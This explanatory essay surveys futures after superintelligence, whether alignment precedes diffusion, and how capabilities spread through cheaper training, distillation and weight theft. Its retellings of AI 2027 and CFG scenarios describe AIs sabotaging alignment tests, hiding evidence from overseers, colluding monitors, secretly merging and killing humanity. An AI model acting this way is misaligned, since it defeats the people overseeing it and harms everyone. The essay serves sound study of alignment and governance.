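# What could follow superintelligence, and why it matters whether AI is aligned before it spreads

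## Superintelligence, alignment and the spread of AI

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but researchers, executives and philosophers have written about what might follow. Their accounts range from shared abundance to permanent rule by a handful of people to human extinction. Much of the disagreement is over whether developers will learn to make very capable AI do what they intend before many people have access to it, or only afterwards.

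In the first essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where there is room to be better. The definition leaves out tasks like tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, trial lawyers and molecular biologists, and could do the same in most other fields, would meet the definition. Such a system could still be far less capable than is physically possible, so making one superintelligence safe doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe.

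Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. For example, a model might design a more efficient training method, and a successor trained that way might find the next such method in half the time. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose one improvement doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size requires one and a half times as much work, it takes three quarters as long, and progress accelerates. If it requires three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though the AI is better.

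Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, an aligned assistant fixes the bug, but a misaligned one might delete the test.

Diffusion is the spread of a given level of capability from its first developers to others. Suppose a company builds a model in January that can break into banking software, a rival matches it in June, and in October someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The capability has then diffused from one company to the general public. The first company's lead, the time it is ahead of the next developer, was five months. The lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and when a wider group can get it, was nine months for the public. (The real lag for open-weight models is currently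 a matter of months.) The lag differs by group. A government with good spies might have had the January model by February. Outsiders tend to underestimate the lag because they start counting when a company releases a model, and the company may have been using it privately for some time.

### Whose wishes count

The word "aligned" does not specify whose wishes the AI should follow. Under intent alignment, the AI does what the people controlling it want, whatever that is. Under value alignment, the AI acts on good values of its own and may refuse its controllers.

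Suppose a ruler who is about to lose an election orders an AI to help cancel it. An intent-aligned AI that is working correctly drafts the emergency decree, picks the legal pretext most likely to survive in court, and works out which officers would refuse and who could replace them. A value-aligned AI declines, and the ruler has to find people willing to do the job. How much further such an AI should go, for instance by warning the election commission, is a separate dispute. An AI that is misaligned in both senses might help, refuse or pretend to help, in pursuit of something that neither the ruler nor its makers wanted.

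People who talk about alignment being "solved" usually mean intent alignment. Carlsmith gives a careful definition of solving this problem. He counts an AI as having gone rogue when it seeks power without its user or designer intending it to, for example by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or ignoring instructions. In his definition, people have solved the problem once they have built superintelligent agents, have avoided losing control to rogue ones, and can safely get from their agents the main useful work those agents could do if they tried their best. The definition doesn't restrict what the work is for, and Carlsmith says explicitly that a totalitarian regime could have access to the benefits of superintelligence, in his sense, and use it mostly for bad ends.

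Under his definition, an AI that refuses to help a ruler cancel an election is not rogue if its designer built it to refuse such orders, even if the ruler is annoyed. But if the ruler's own engineers trained it to obey, refusing would be a defect and helping to cancel the election would be correct behaviour.

Solving alignment in the usual sense would remove the danger of AI acting against everybody's wishes, but people could still do harm with AI that obeys them. If only a few people have such AI, the danger comes from them, and if everyone has it, from whoever has the worst intentions. Value alignment would help in both cases, but somebody has to choose the values. If they choose badly, or training instils the values imperfectly, the AI may refuse to obey the people trying to correct it.

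### Altman's sequence

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and describes it as a superintelligence research company before anything else. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he tentatively suggests that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he takes to mean robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

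Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which is extremely good at keeping people scrolling by serving a short-term preference at the expense of a long-term one. By that standard, an AI can give users exactly what they want in the moment and still be misaligned. His goal is therefore broader than intent alignment, and an AI that met it would presumably refuse the ruler. But he gives no method for finding out what people collectively want. He leaves the definition of "collective alignment" to a conversation he hopes the world will start soon. He raises it when discussing wide distribution, although developers need the definition to complete the earlier step of solving alignment. If they achieve only intent alignment and declare the problem solved, they will go on to distribute obedient AI.

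Aligning superintelligence before it spreads works only if developers can finish aligning it, somebody can hold it back until they do, and spreading it afterwards is safe.

Alignment is probably not something anyone can finish. Carlsmith acknowledges that meeting his deliberately modest standard for it would not ensure that people could make still more capable systems safe, do so while keeping pace with reckless competitors, or even stay in control for the next few decades. A developer could build a safe superintelligence and, three months later, an unsafe successor. Carlsmith replies that people would by then have safe, superintelligent help with the successor, and that if the AI could find no safe way to go further, unaided humans would hardly have done better. This seems right if there is time to act on the AI's advice, but it is less reassuring if a careless rival is only a month behind.

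Altman writes "then" but describes no mechanism for holding the capability back. If alignment becomes reliable *a* months after the first superintelligence runs, and others obtain an equivalent system after *d* months, the sequence requires *a* to be smaller than *d*. Developers can reduce *a* by working on alignment in advance. Theft, open release and independent rediscovery all reduce *d*. Until others obtain the system, one developer has sole use of it, which is a danger of its own if the system simply obeys.

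Altman's case for spreading superintelligence afterwards rests on society being resilient and quick to adapt. He expects many mistakes, some of them serious, and wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets. As a precedent, he cites how people found new work after the industrial revolution. His argument holds only if the mistakes stay small enough for people to learn from them, and job losses test society's resilience less severely than an epidemic started by one person with an obedient superintelligence would. The bounds must also be enforced. A value-aligned AI could do some of this itself by refusing requests that break them, but an intent-aligned AI would need outside enforcement.

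### The forecasts of late 2026

Altman described AI's help with AI research as a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. Measurements since then have made it a practical matter whether alignment comes before AI spreads. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. That is an eightfold increase per year. If two developers were on the same curve eight months apart, the leader's models would handle tasks about four times as long.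 In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, the most bullish of them gave the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

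METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, they had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

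The group's extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

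If the forecast is even roughly right, there are two problems with Altman's sequence of aligning AI before it spreads. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the training recipe for one and maybe the model weights. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Automating AI research would not necessarily lead to superintelligence soon after. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moves strongly towards thinking that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments may limit how much additional AI labour speeds up progress. He thinks a twofold speed-up without hitting that limit is evidence against the most pessimistic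 versions of this argument, but progress could still hit the limit a bit later.

METR also found a weakness that matters particularly for alignment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Much alignment research consists of judging whether a reassuring result means what it appears to mean, which no automatic checker can settle. AI could therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, which would move the gap between *a* and *d* in the wrong direction.

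In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that this discussion puts too much weight on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast it changes society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still spend years in clinical trials unless someone reforms how trials work. Narayanan and Kapoor took this position earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

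They are also less convinced by the evidence for recursive self-improvement, most of which comes from tasks that are easy to score. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan has argued separately that even if AI took over every task that people can specify, people would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks, which would slow things down and help keep humans in control. He makes an exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, and thinks regulators should focus on that case.

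Kapoor and colleagues disagree with both Altman and the AI Futures group about which should come first, alignment or the spread of AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections besides alignment and keeping AI from spreading. They consider resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence. Their point that slow institutions delay AI's effects seems stronger for benefits than for harms, though. A new drug needs a regulator, a hospital and a doctor willing to prescribe it, but an attack on the hospital's computers needs none of them. Slow institutions may also delay defences for longer than they delay attacks.

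## The futures that have been described

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted futures by how many powers would remain at the top. A unipolar outcome has one dominant decision-maker, which he called a singleton and which could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government. A developer could become a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all its rivals combined. In a multipolar outcome, several comparable powers remain, and Bostrom worried that cheap digital workers would then push human wages below subsistence. A multipolar world could also become unipolar later.

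The number of AIs affects how much room there is for mistakes. The builders of a single dominant AI get one attempt at aligning it, because afterwards nobody is strong enough to correct it. If there are many AIs of similar strength, people can learn from the early failures, and well-behaved AIs can help contain a dangerous one unless attack is much easier than defence. But with many builders, somebody will probably get alignment wrong, and competition may favour the AIs that devote the least effort to looking after people. The number also affects whether agreements are possible. Four giant systems might keep an agreement with one another and with humanity, but nobody could make one on behalf of billions of competing copies.

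*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures that the physicist Max Tegmark set out in *Life 3.0* the same year. They differ mostly in how people and machines get along. Superintelligence exists in eight of them and is never built in the other four. Where it exists, it might respect people's property ("Libertarian Utopia"), run society under strict rules that most people welcome ("Benevolent Dictator"), keep some humans as if in a zoo ("Zookeeper") or get rid of humans ("Conquerors"). Humans control a superintelligence in only one future, "Enslaved God", and Conn notes that the results could be good or bad depending on the controllers. Intent alignment would produce this future if only a few people had the AI.

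*The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts five scenarios by speed of progress and centralisation, and gives each two endings. In "Plateau", progress stalls. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate with useful but limited agents. In "Diplomacy", a rogue AI frightens governments into cooperating, and in "Arms race", the United States and China militarise the technology. In "Take-off", AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, and it becomes widely available. "Plateau" already looks unlikely. It has capabilities levelling off by late 2026 for lack of data and money, but METR was measuring some of the fastest progress so far at that time.

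*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, describes eight futures involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The paper considers centralised and decentralised development, each with four possible outcomes: the United States is strengthened, its rivals are strengthened, both are weakened, or development halts. For example, centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s" and China in "Authoritarian Advantage", while decentralised development weakens both sides in "The Wild Frontier". The paper doesn't sort the futures by whether the AI is aligned, although alignment would seem to determine many of the outcomes.

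### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a single scenario month by month, in enough detail to show when people lose or keep control. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its models to help build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and the model has come to care about research and influence rather than the written rules it is supposed to follow. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

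The safety team finds hints of this. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover. The evidence isn't proof, and DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and a new Oversight Committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 against in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

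In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4, running as 300,000 copies at sixty times human speed, builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The older AIs that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or on its side. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. China, frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. Most people are delighted with how things are going in December 2027, which is probably the last month in which they could have kept control.

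Over the next year Agent-5 spreads through the government, the economy and the armed forces. China's AI is misaligned as well, and both AIs persuade their militaries to build up robot weapons. In 2029 the two countries make peace by replacing both systems with Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs that designed it, though the countries believe it will serve everybody. Consensus-1 waits until it is very unlikely to lose, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

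In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about the same past work, and the copies, unable to coordinate their answers, tell lies that contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned and speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. But it reasons in readable English, so it can't plot without people noticing. Researchers try out training methods on it and read its reasoning to see which of the intended goals took hold. By January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2. It helps them check the next model, whose reasoning people can no longer read directly, and they repeat the process until they reach Safer-4, a superintelligence,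 in April.

Altman's sequence requires developers to finish alignment before rivals catch up, but DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in December, a month before Safer-2. OpenBrain recovers because it has far more computing power. In November the President used emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raised its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent can't risk slowing down, so it settles for an alignment method that looks convincing but doesn't work. Its AI then secretly agrees with Safer-4 to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. In 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government, and countries begin joining a world government that the United States controls in practice.

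At the end of the 2028 story, Safer-4 is controlled by the Oversight Committee, which by then consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some insiders have fantasised about taking over the world, but they hold back partly because they don't trust one another. The committee's rules build on that distrust. Every member must approve changes to the AI's principles and can read every other member's conversations with it. The committee also gives both sides in the 2028 election the same AI help.

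Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement can last. The committee might give up its power, perhaps to Congress first and then to the public, or it might use the AI to end democracy, in which case it could probably stay in power indefinitely. They consider both plausible and don't choose between them. They don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, and they say it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. Merging six companies' computing power preserved OpenBrain's lead, but it is also a large part of why so few people end up in control.

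### Life in four kinds of future

These accounts can be grouped by whether the AI is aligned and whether few or many people hold it. "Aligned" here means at least intent-aligned, and "few" means something like one government, a handful of companies or a committee. If the AI is unaligned, nobody really controls it, so "holding" it only means running it.

| | Few hold it | Many hold it |
|---|---|---|
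| Aligned | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending; Tegmark's "Enslaved God"; RAND's "The New '90s" and "Authoritarian Advantage" | Altman's hoped-for outcome; Tegmark's "Libertarian Utopia"; CFG's "The cognitive revolution" |
| Unaligned | *AI 2027*, race ending; Tegmark's "Conquerors" and "Zookeeper" | CFG's "Loss of control", until the AIs merge |

We infer that the RAND futures belong in the top row, because a state can hardly gain from AGI that doesn't do what the state wants.

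When a few people control aligned AI, life could be very comfortable. In the slowdown ending's 2029, everyone has enough to live on, cities are safe, and people carry a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly, except on certain topics. The government's surveillance system mostly targets real crime. But a citizen who wanted to campaign against the committee would have to plan the campaign with an adviser the committee controls. Going on strike wouldn't help either, because machines do nearly all the work.

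When many people have aligned AI, no single committee controls it. By 2032 in the scenario "The cognitive revolution", caregivers, artists and mentors have gained prestige, most countries pay a basic income, and AI systems regularly consult people about decisions. The danger is that some people will use their AI to do harm. Earlier in the same scenario, terrorists use an open-weight model without safeguards to design a virus, which they release at an international airport. Intelligence agencies with superintelligent AI notice in time, and only a few travellers die.

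If a few people hold unaligned AI, it may be years before they find out that it is unaligned. In the race ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, medicine cures most diseases, poverty ends, and people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery. The economic boom is described in almost the same words in both endings, down to politicians' unusual generosity towards people who have lost their jobs, so somebody living through it couldn't tell from daily life which ending they were in.

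A world where many people hold unaligned AI looks more chaotic from the start. In the run-up to "Loss of control", rogue agents spread across the internet and poorly defended services keep going down. Most of the advanced AIs turn out to be misaligned, each in a different way. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day. The AIs have secretly agreed to build a single successor whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. A few of the AIs care about people, so the successor sets aside comfortable enclaves that together cover an area about the size of North America. The human population falls to 220 million by 2196.

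In both of these stories, unaligned AIs merge instead of keeping each other in check, as people might hope they would. Having more of them helps a little in CFG's version, because it is more likely that some will care somewhat about humans.

### How the order of events limits the choice

Superintelligence will almost certainly begin in few hands, since somebody has to build it first. If it is unaligned, its developer can still fix it as long as people can switch it off, a period that lasts about three months in *AI 2027*. If the developer fixes it in time, the holders can share aligned AI whenever they like. They can also refuse, and if they entrench themselves well enough, nobody can make them.

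If AI spreads before it is aligned, a later fix has to reach everyone who runs a copy, because nobody can recall model weights once they are on the internet. If a thousand groups have the model and 99 percent of them install the fix, ten groups still have the unaligned version. The harm from those ten copies might range from a minor problem for the police to the end of civilisation, depending on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm.

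Aligning AI before it spreads therefore keeps both aligned futures available. If AI spreads first, the future in which a few people hold aligned AI is mostly out of reach, and the future in which many people hold it depends on nearly everybody's cooperation. The argument is weaker for AI that isn't yet very dangerous. Early releases of weak systems let people find faults while those faults are still survivable. And if the technology is inside companies rather than on people's hard drives, a government can still gather it back into a few hands, as the President does in the slowdown ending.

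Withholding AI from release could also delay alignment. In "Unstable pause", one of the endings of CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario, the United States and China forbid companies to release more capable models but let them continue development internally. Academic laboratories and foreign safety institutes can then test their ideas only on older models, which may not be sophisticated enough to hide deception. Alignment falls behind as capabilities advance. Such a ban gives developers more time to align AI before others get it, but it also makes alignment take longer.

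### Cases the grid handles badly

An AI can be aligned to some people and not to others. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 serves its American masters well and hopes to help them fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. A Chinese official would be unlikely to call that future aligned. The same world also contains a second, misaligned superintelligence, and the two divide up space according to their relative power. Classifying this ending properly would require knowing how much of the world's power aligned AI holds and whose wishes that AI follows.

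People could also lose influence without any takeover, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. "The cognitive revolution" is in the most attractive corner of the grid, but by 2030 the humans who nominally lead organisations mainly approve what the AI recommends, because it is nearly always right. Many people partly withdraw from civic life, and the automated economy becomes too complex for anyone to understand. Some of the AIs have started putting resources into mathematical problems they enjoy, even when this conflicts with what people need. Yet it is hard to point to a decision anyone would have wanted to reverse.

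The grid covers only what happens to humans, which is a serious omission if AIs have welfare of their own. Almost half a million copies of Safer-4 work around the clock at forty times human speed, which adds up to nearly 20 million years of thinking per calendar year. If those copies can suffer, their treatment might matter more than anything else in the story, and "Enslaved God" would be a fairly literal name. In Tegmark's "Descendants", by contrast, AIs replace humanity but give it a graceful exit, so that people see them much as proud parents see a gifted child. On the grid, this would count as a failure or a success depending on whether people had really wanted to be replaced.

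A halt before superintelligence doesn't fit any of these categories. In Tegmark's list, the deliberate halts are permanent and unpleasant. Either a surveillance state bans certain research ("1984") or people return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish ("Reversion"). In RAND's "The Corked Bottle", as geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises it, the world stops AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

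A temporary halt is more like a delay in choosing among the four futures. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly. Kokotajlo wants them to be transparent about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders can check their work. The plan would avoid handing control to one committee, but it would also help those who are behind catch up, so it depends heavily on whether the slowdown can be enforced.

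### How far to trust scenarios

Writing a detailed story forces the writer to check that its parts fit together. CFG checked for consistency systematically. It began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether a binding international agreement exists. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

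Even checks for consistency depend on the checker's assumptions. For futures without an international agreement, CFG ruled out any in which one developer leads the world by at least a year and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Those conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both would be true if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else. RAND included a Chinese lead among its eight futures.

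None of these collections gives probabilities. Pavel and colleagues chose high-impact futures over likely ones and tested them in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. CFG left out futures that combine powerful open-weight models with no large-scale misuse because misuse is more relevant to policy, but it says this combination isn't unlikely. Anyone who treated CFG's scenarios as a representative sample would overestimate how dangerous open models are. Similarly, two of RAND's eight futures end in a halt, but that doesn't mean the chance of a halt is 25 percent.

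*AI 2027* is different because Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. One of the group had written a scenario in 2021 that correctly foresaw chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million, though it got many other things wrong. That record is some reason to take the group's judgement seriously. But they reached the race ending by asking what would happen next, and wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one. Any story this detailed is also unlikely to come true as written. If it has twenty steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before, there is about a 12 percent chance that all of them happen.

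Scenarios are useful for finding the points where the future could branch. In both *AI 2027* and CFG's "Diplomacy", one important branch point is whether people can tell what an AI is thinking. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in English, and in CFG's "Licensed utopia" a breakthrough lets researchers detect deception. In "Unstable pause", models stop reasoning in readable text and alignment falls behind. This overlap is a good reason to study the question, but the two groups didn't work independently. CFG and the *AI 2027* team exchanged feedback while both were writing, and CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments.

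## How AI capabilities spread from the leaders to others

In *AI 2027*, the leading American developer is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, and much of the plot follows from that short lead. How long a real developer's lead would last depends on how others could get the same capabilities. They might train an equivalent model, either by spending as much as the leader did or by waiting until training is cheaper. They might also download a released model, train their own on a better model's answers, steal the weights, or hire people who know how to build one. These routes differ greatly in speed. Stealing weights takes about as long as copying a file, while a university might need to wait years for training to become cheap enough.

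### Falling training costs

Training a model to any fixed standard gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips did more computation per dollar, and better algorithms needed less computation. Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

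p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts an investment of i dollars into a number of computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance p. Both functions improve every year.

Improvements in efficiency have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, which helps the leaders as well. Suppose a large company, a mid-sized firm and a lone programmer all keep their budgets constant, and that a certain level of performance is enough to find serious security holes in software. The company reaches that level first, then the firm, then the programmer. By the time the programmer reaches it, the same improvements have given the company a much better model, so the firm and the programmer have gained the capability without catching up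 with the company.

Followers catch up if useful performance has a ceiling. Classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain. Some dangerous capabilities may have ceilings too. Once a model can help someone start a pandemic, a better model may not add much.

If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is

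cost(t) = cost(0) / g^t

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the part of g that comes from algorithms. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability is k log F + b, where F is the number of operations used to train it and b is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since each family uses one training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

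At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million after about 2.6 years (when 6^t reaches 100) and $1 million after about 3.9 years. But the estimate of six is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave estimates of about 4, 5 and 20, with confidence intervals running from 1 to 50. The estimate of six also leaves out hardware improvements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, which would raise g from 6 to 7.8. The same paper uses an older estimate of 3 for algorithms.

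| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Years until $1 billion becomes $10 million | Years until it becomes $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate, algorithms only | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 7.8 | The same, plus cheaper hardware | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | Llama 3.1 family alone | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Ho and colleagues also assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, because they didn't have enough data to test this. If new algorithms mainly help very large runs, people with $1 million will wait longer than the table suggests.

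Secrecy slows this route. The formula assumes that everyone knows the best algorithms, but the leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. A follower whose algorithms are a year out of date would take a year longer than each figure in the table.

### Spending by rivals

A rich rival can pay the current price to train a comparable model instead of waiting for it to fall. Leaders make this harder by raising their own spending. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the cost of training OpenAI's best model rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4.

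On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models advanced by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better algorithms alone, with a fixed amount of computation, would have provided only about 0.3 units a year. A developer that started level with the leaders and kept its computing budget constant would therefore be five and a half months behind them after a year, even if it knew all their methods.

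Individual training runs now seem to matter less than that calculation implies. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. However, Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 operations.

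Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it to run experiments and generate training data. A leading developer therefore spends much of its money working out how to train its model. A rival that learns the method some other way can avoid a large part of the total cost.

Developers who give their models away must also find a way to pay for the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run prospects of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. It also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers who only publish weights don't receive.

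### Released, imitated and stolen models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people get the capability without paying for any training. The developer can withhold the weights or delay publishing them, but once they are published, it can't recall them or enforce its safeguards. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

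Hardware still limits who can run the strongest open-weight models, though not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's measurements, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. Recipients of an open-weight model can run and alter it, but they depend on somebody else for its successor because the release doesn't show them how to build one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe.

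Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a developer could send a million hard programming problems to a competitor's model, keep the answers that pass automatic tests, and train its own model to produce answers like them. The developer's model can then learn in weeks what the competitor's model learned through much more expensive trial and error. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the computation spent on a distilled model's final training run doesn't include all the work that went into it.

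A seller can make distillation harder by closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions or by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. It can also restrict its strongest model to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. But anything that makes a model useful to paying customers also makes it somewhat useful to an imitator. The surest protection is not to sell access at all, because an imitator can't distil a model without seeing its answers. A follower that relies on distillation will therefore stay behind the leader's private models.

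Theft doesn't have this limitation. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that store them to ten megabits per second, the transfer takes about nine days and somebody has a better chance of noticing. Pilz and colleagues expect rival companies, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal models. A successful thief gets the model without waiting for its release and can remove any safeguards, but still needs enough chips to run it on a large scale.

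Developers can therefore lengthen the lag by spending time and money on security. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on weight security and alignment, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's disclosures. Delaying to improve security makes sense even for a developer worried about its lead, because if a spy steals the model on the day it finishes training, the developer has no lead over the spy's employer.

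### People and ideas

Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers had stopped publishing, so improvements in efficiency were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. An engineer can't memorise a terabyte of weights but can easily remember which three of the fifty ideas a company tried worked. A new employer then doesn't have to try the other forty-seven. Companies can slow this down by letting few people know the whole recipe, though this also makes it harder for their researchers to work together.

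Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. It came 130 days after the first closed model with an equal score, and counting back 130 days gives the release date of OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked but had published little about how it trained the model. (OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation. It is often hard to tell from outside which route a follower took.)

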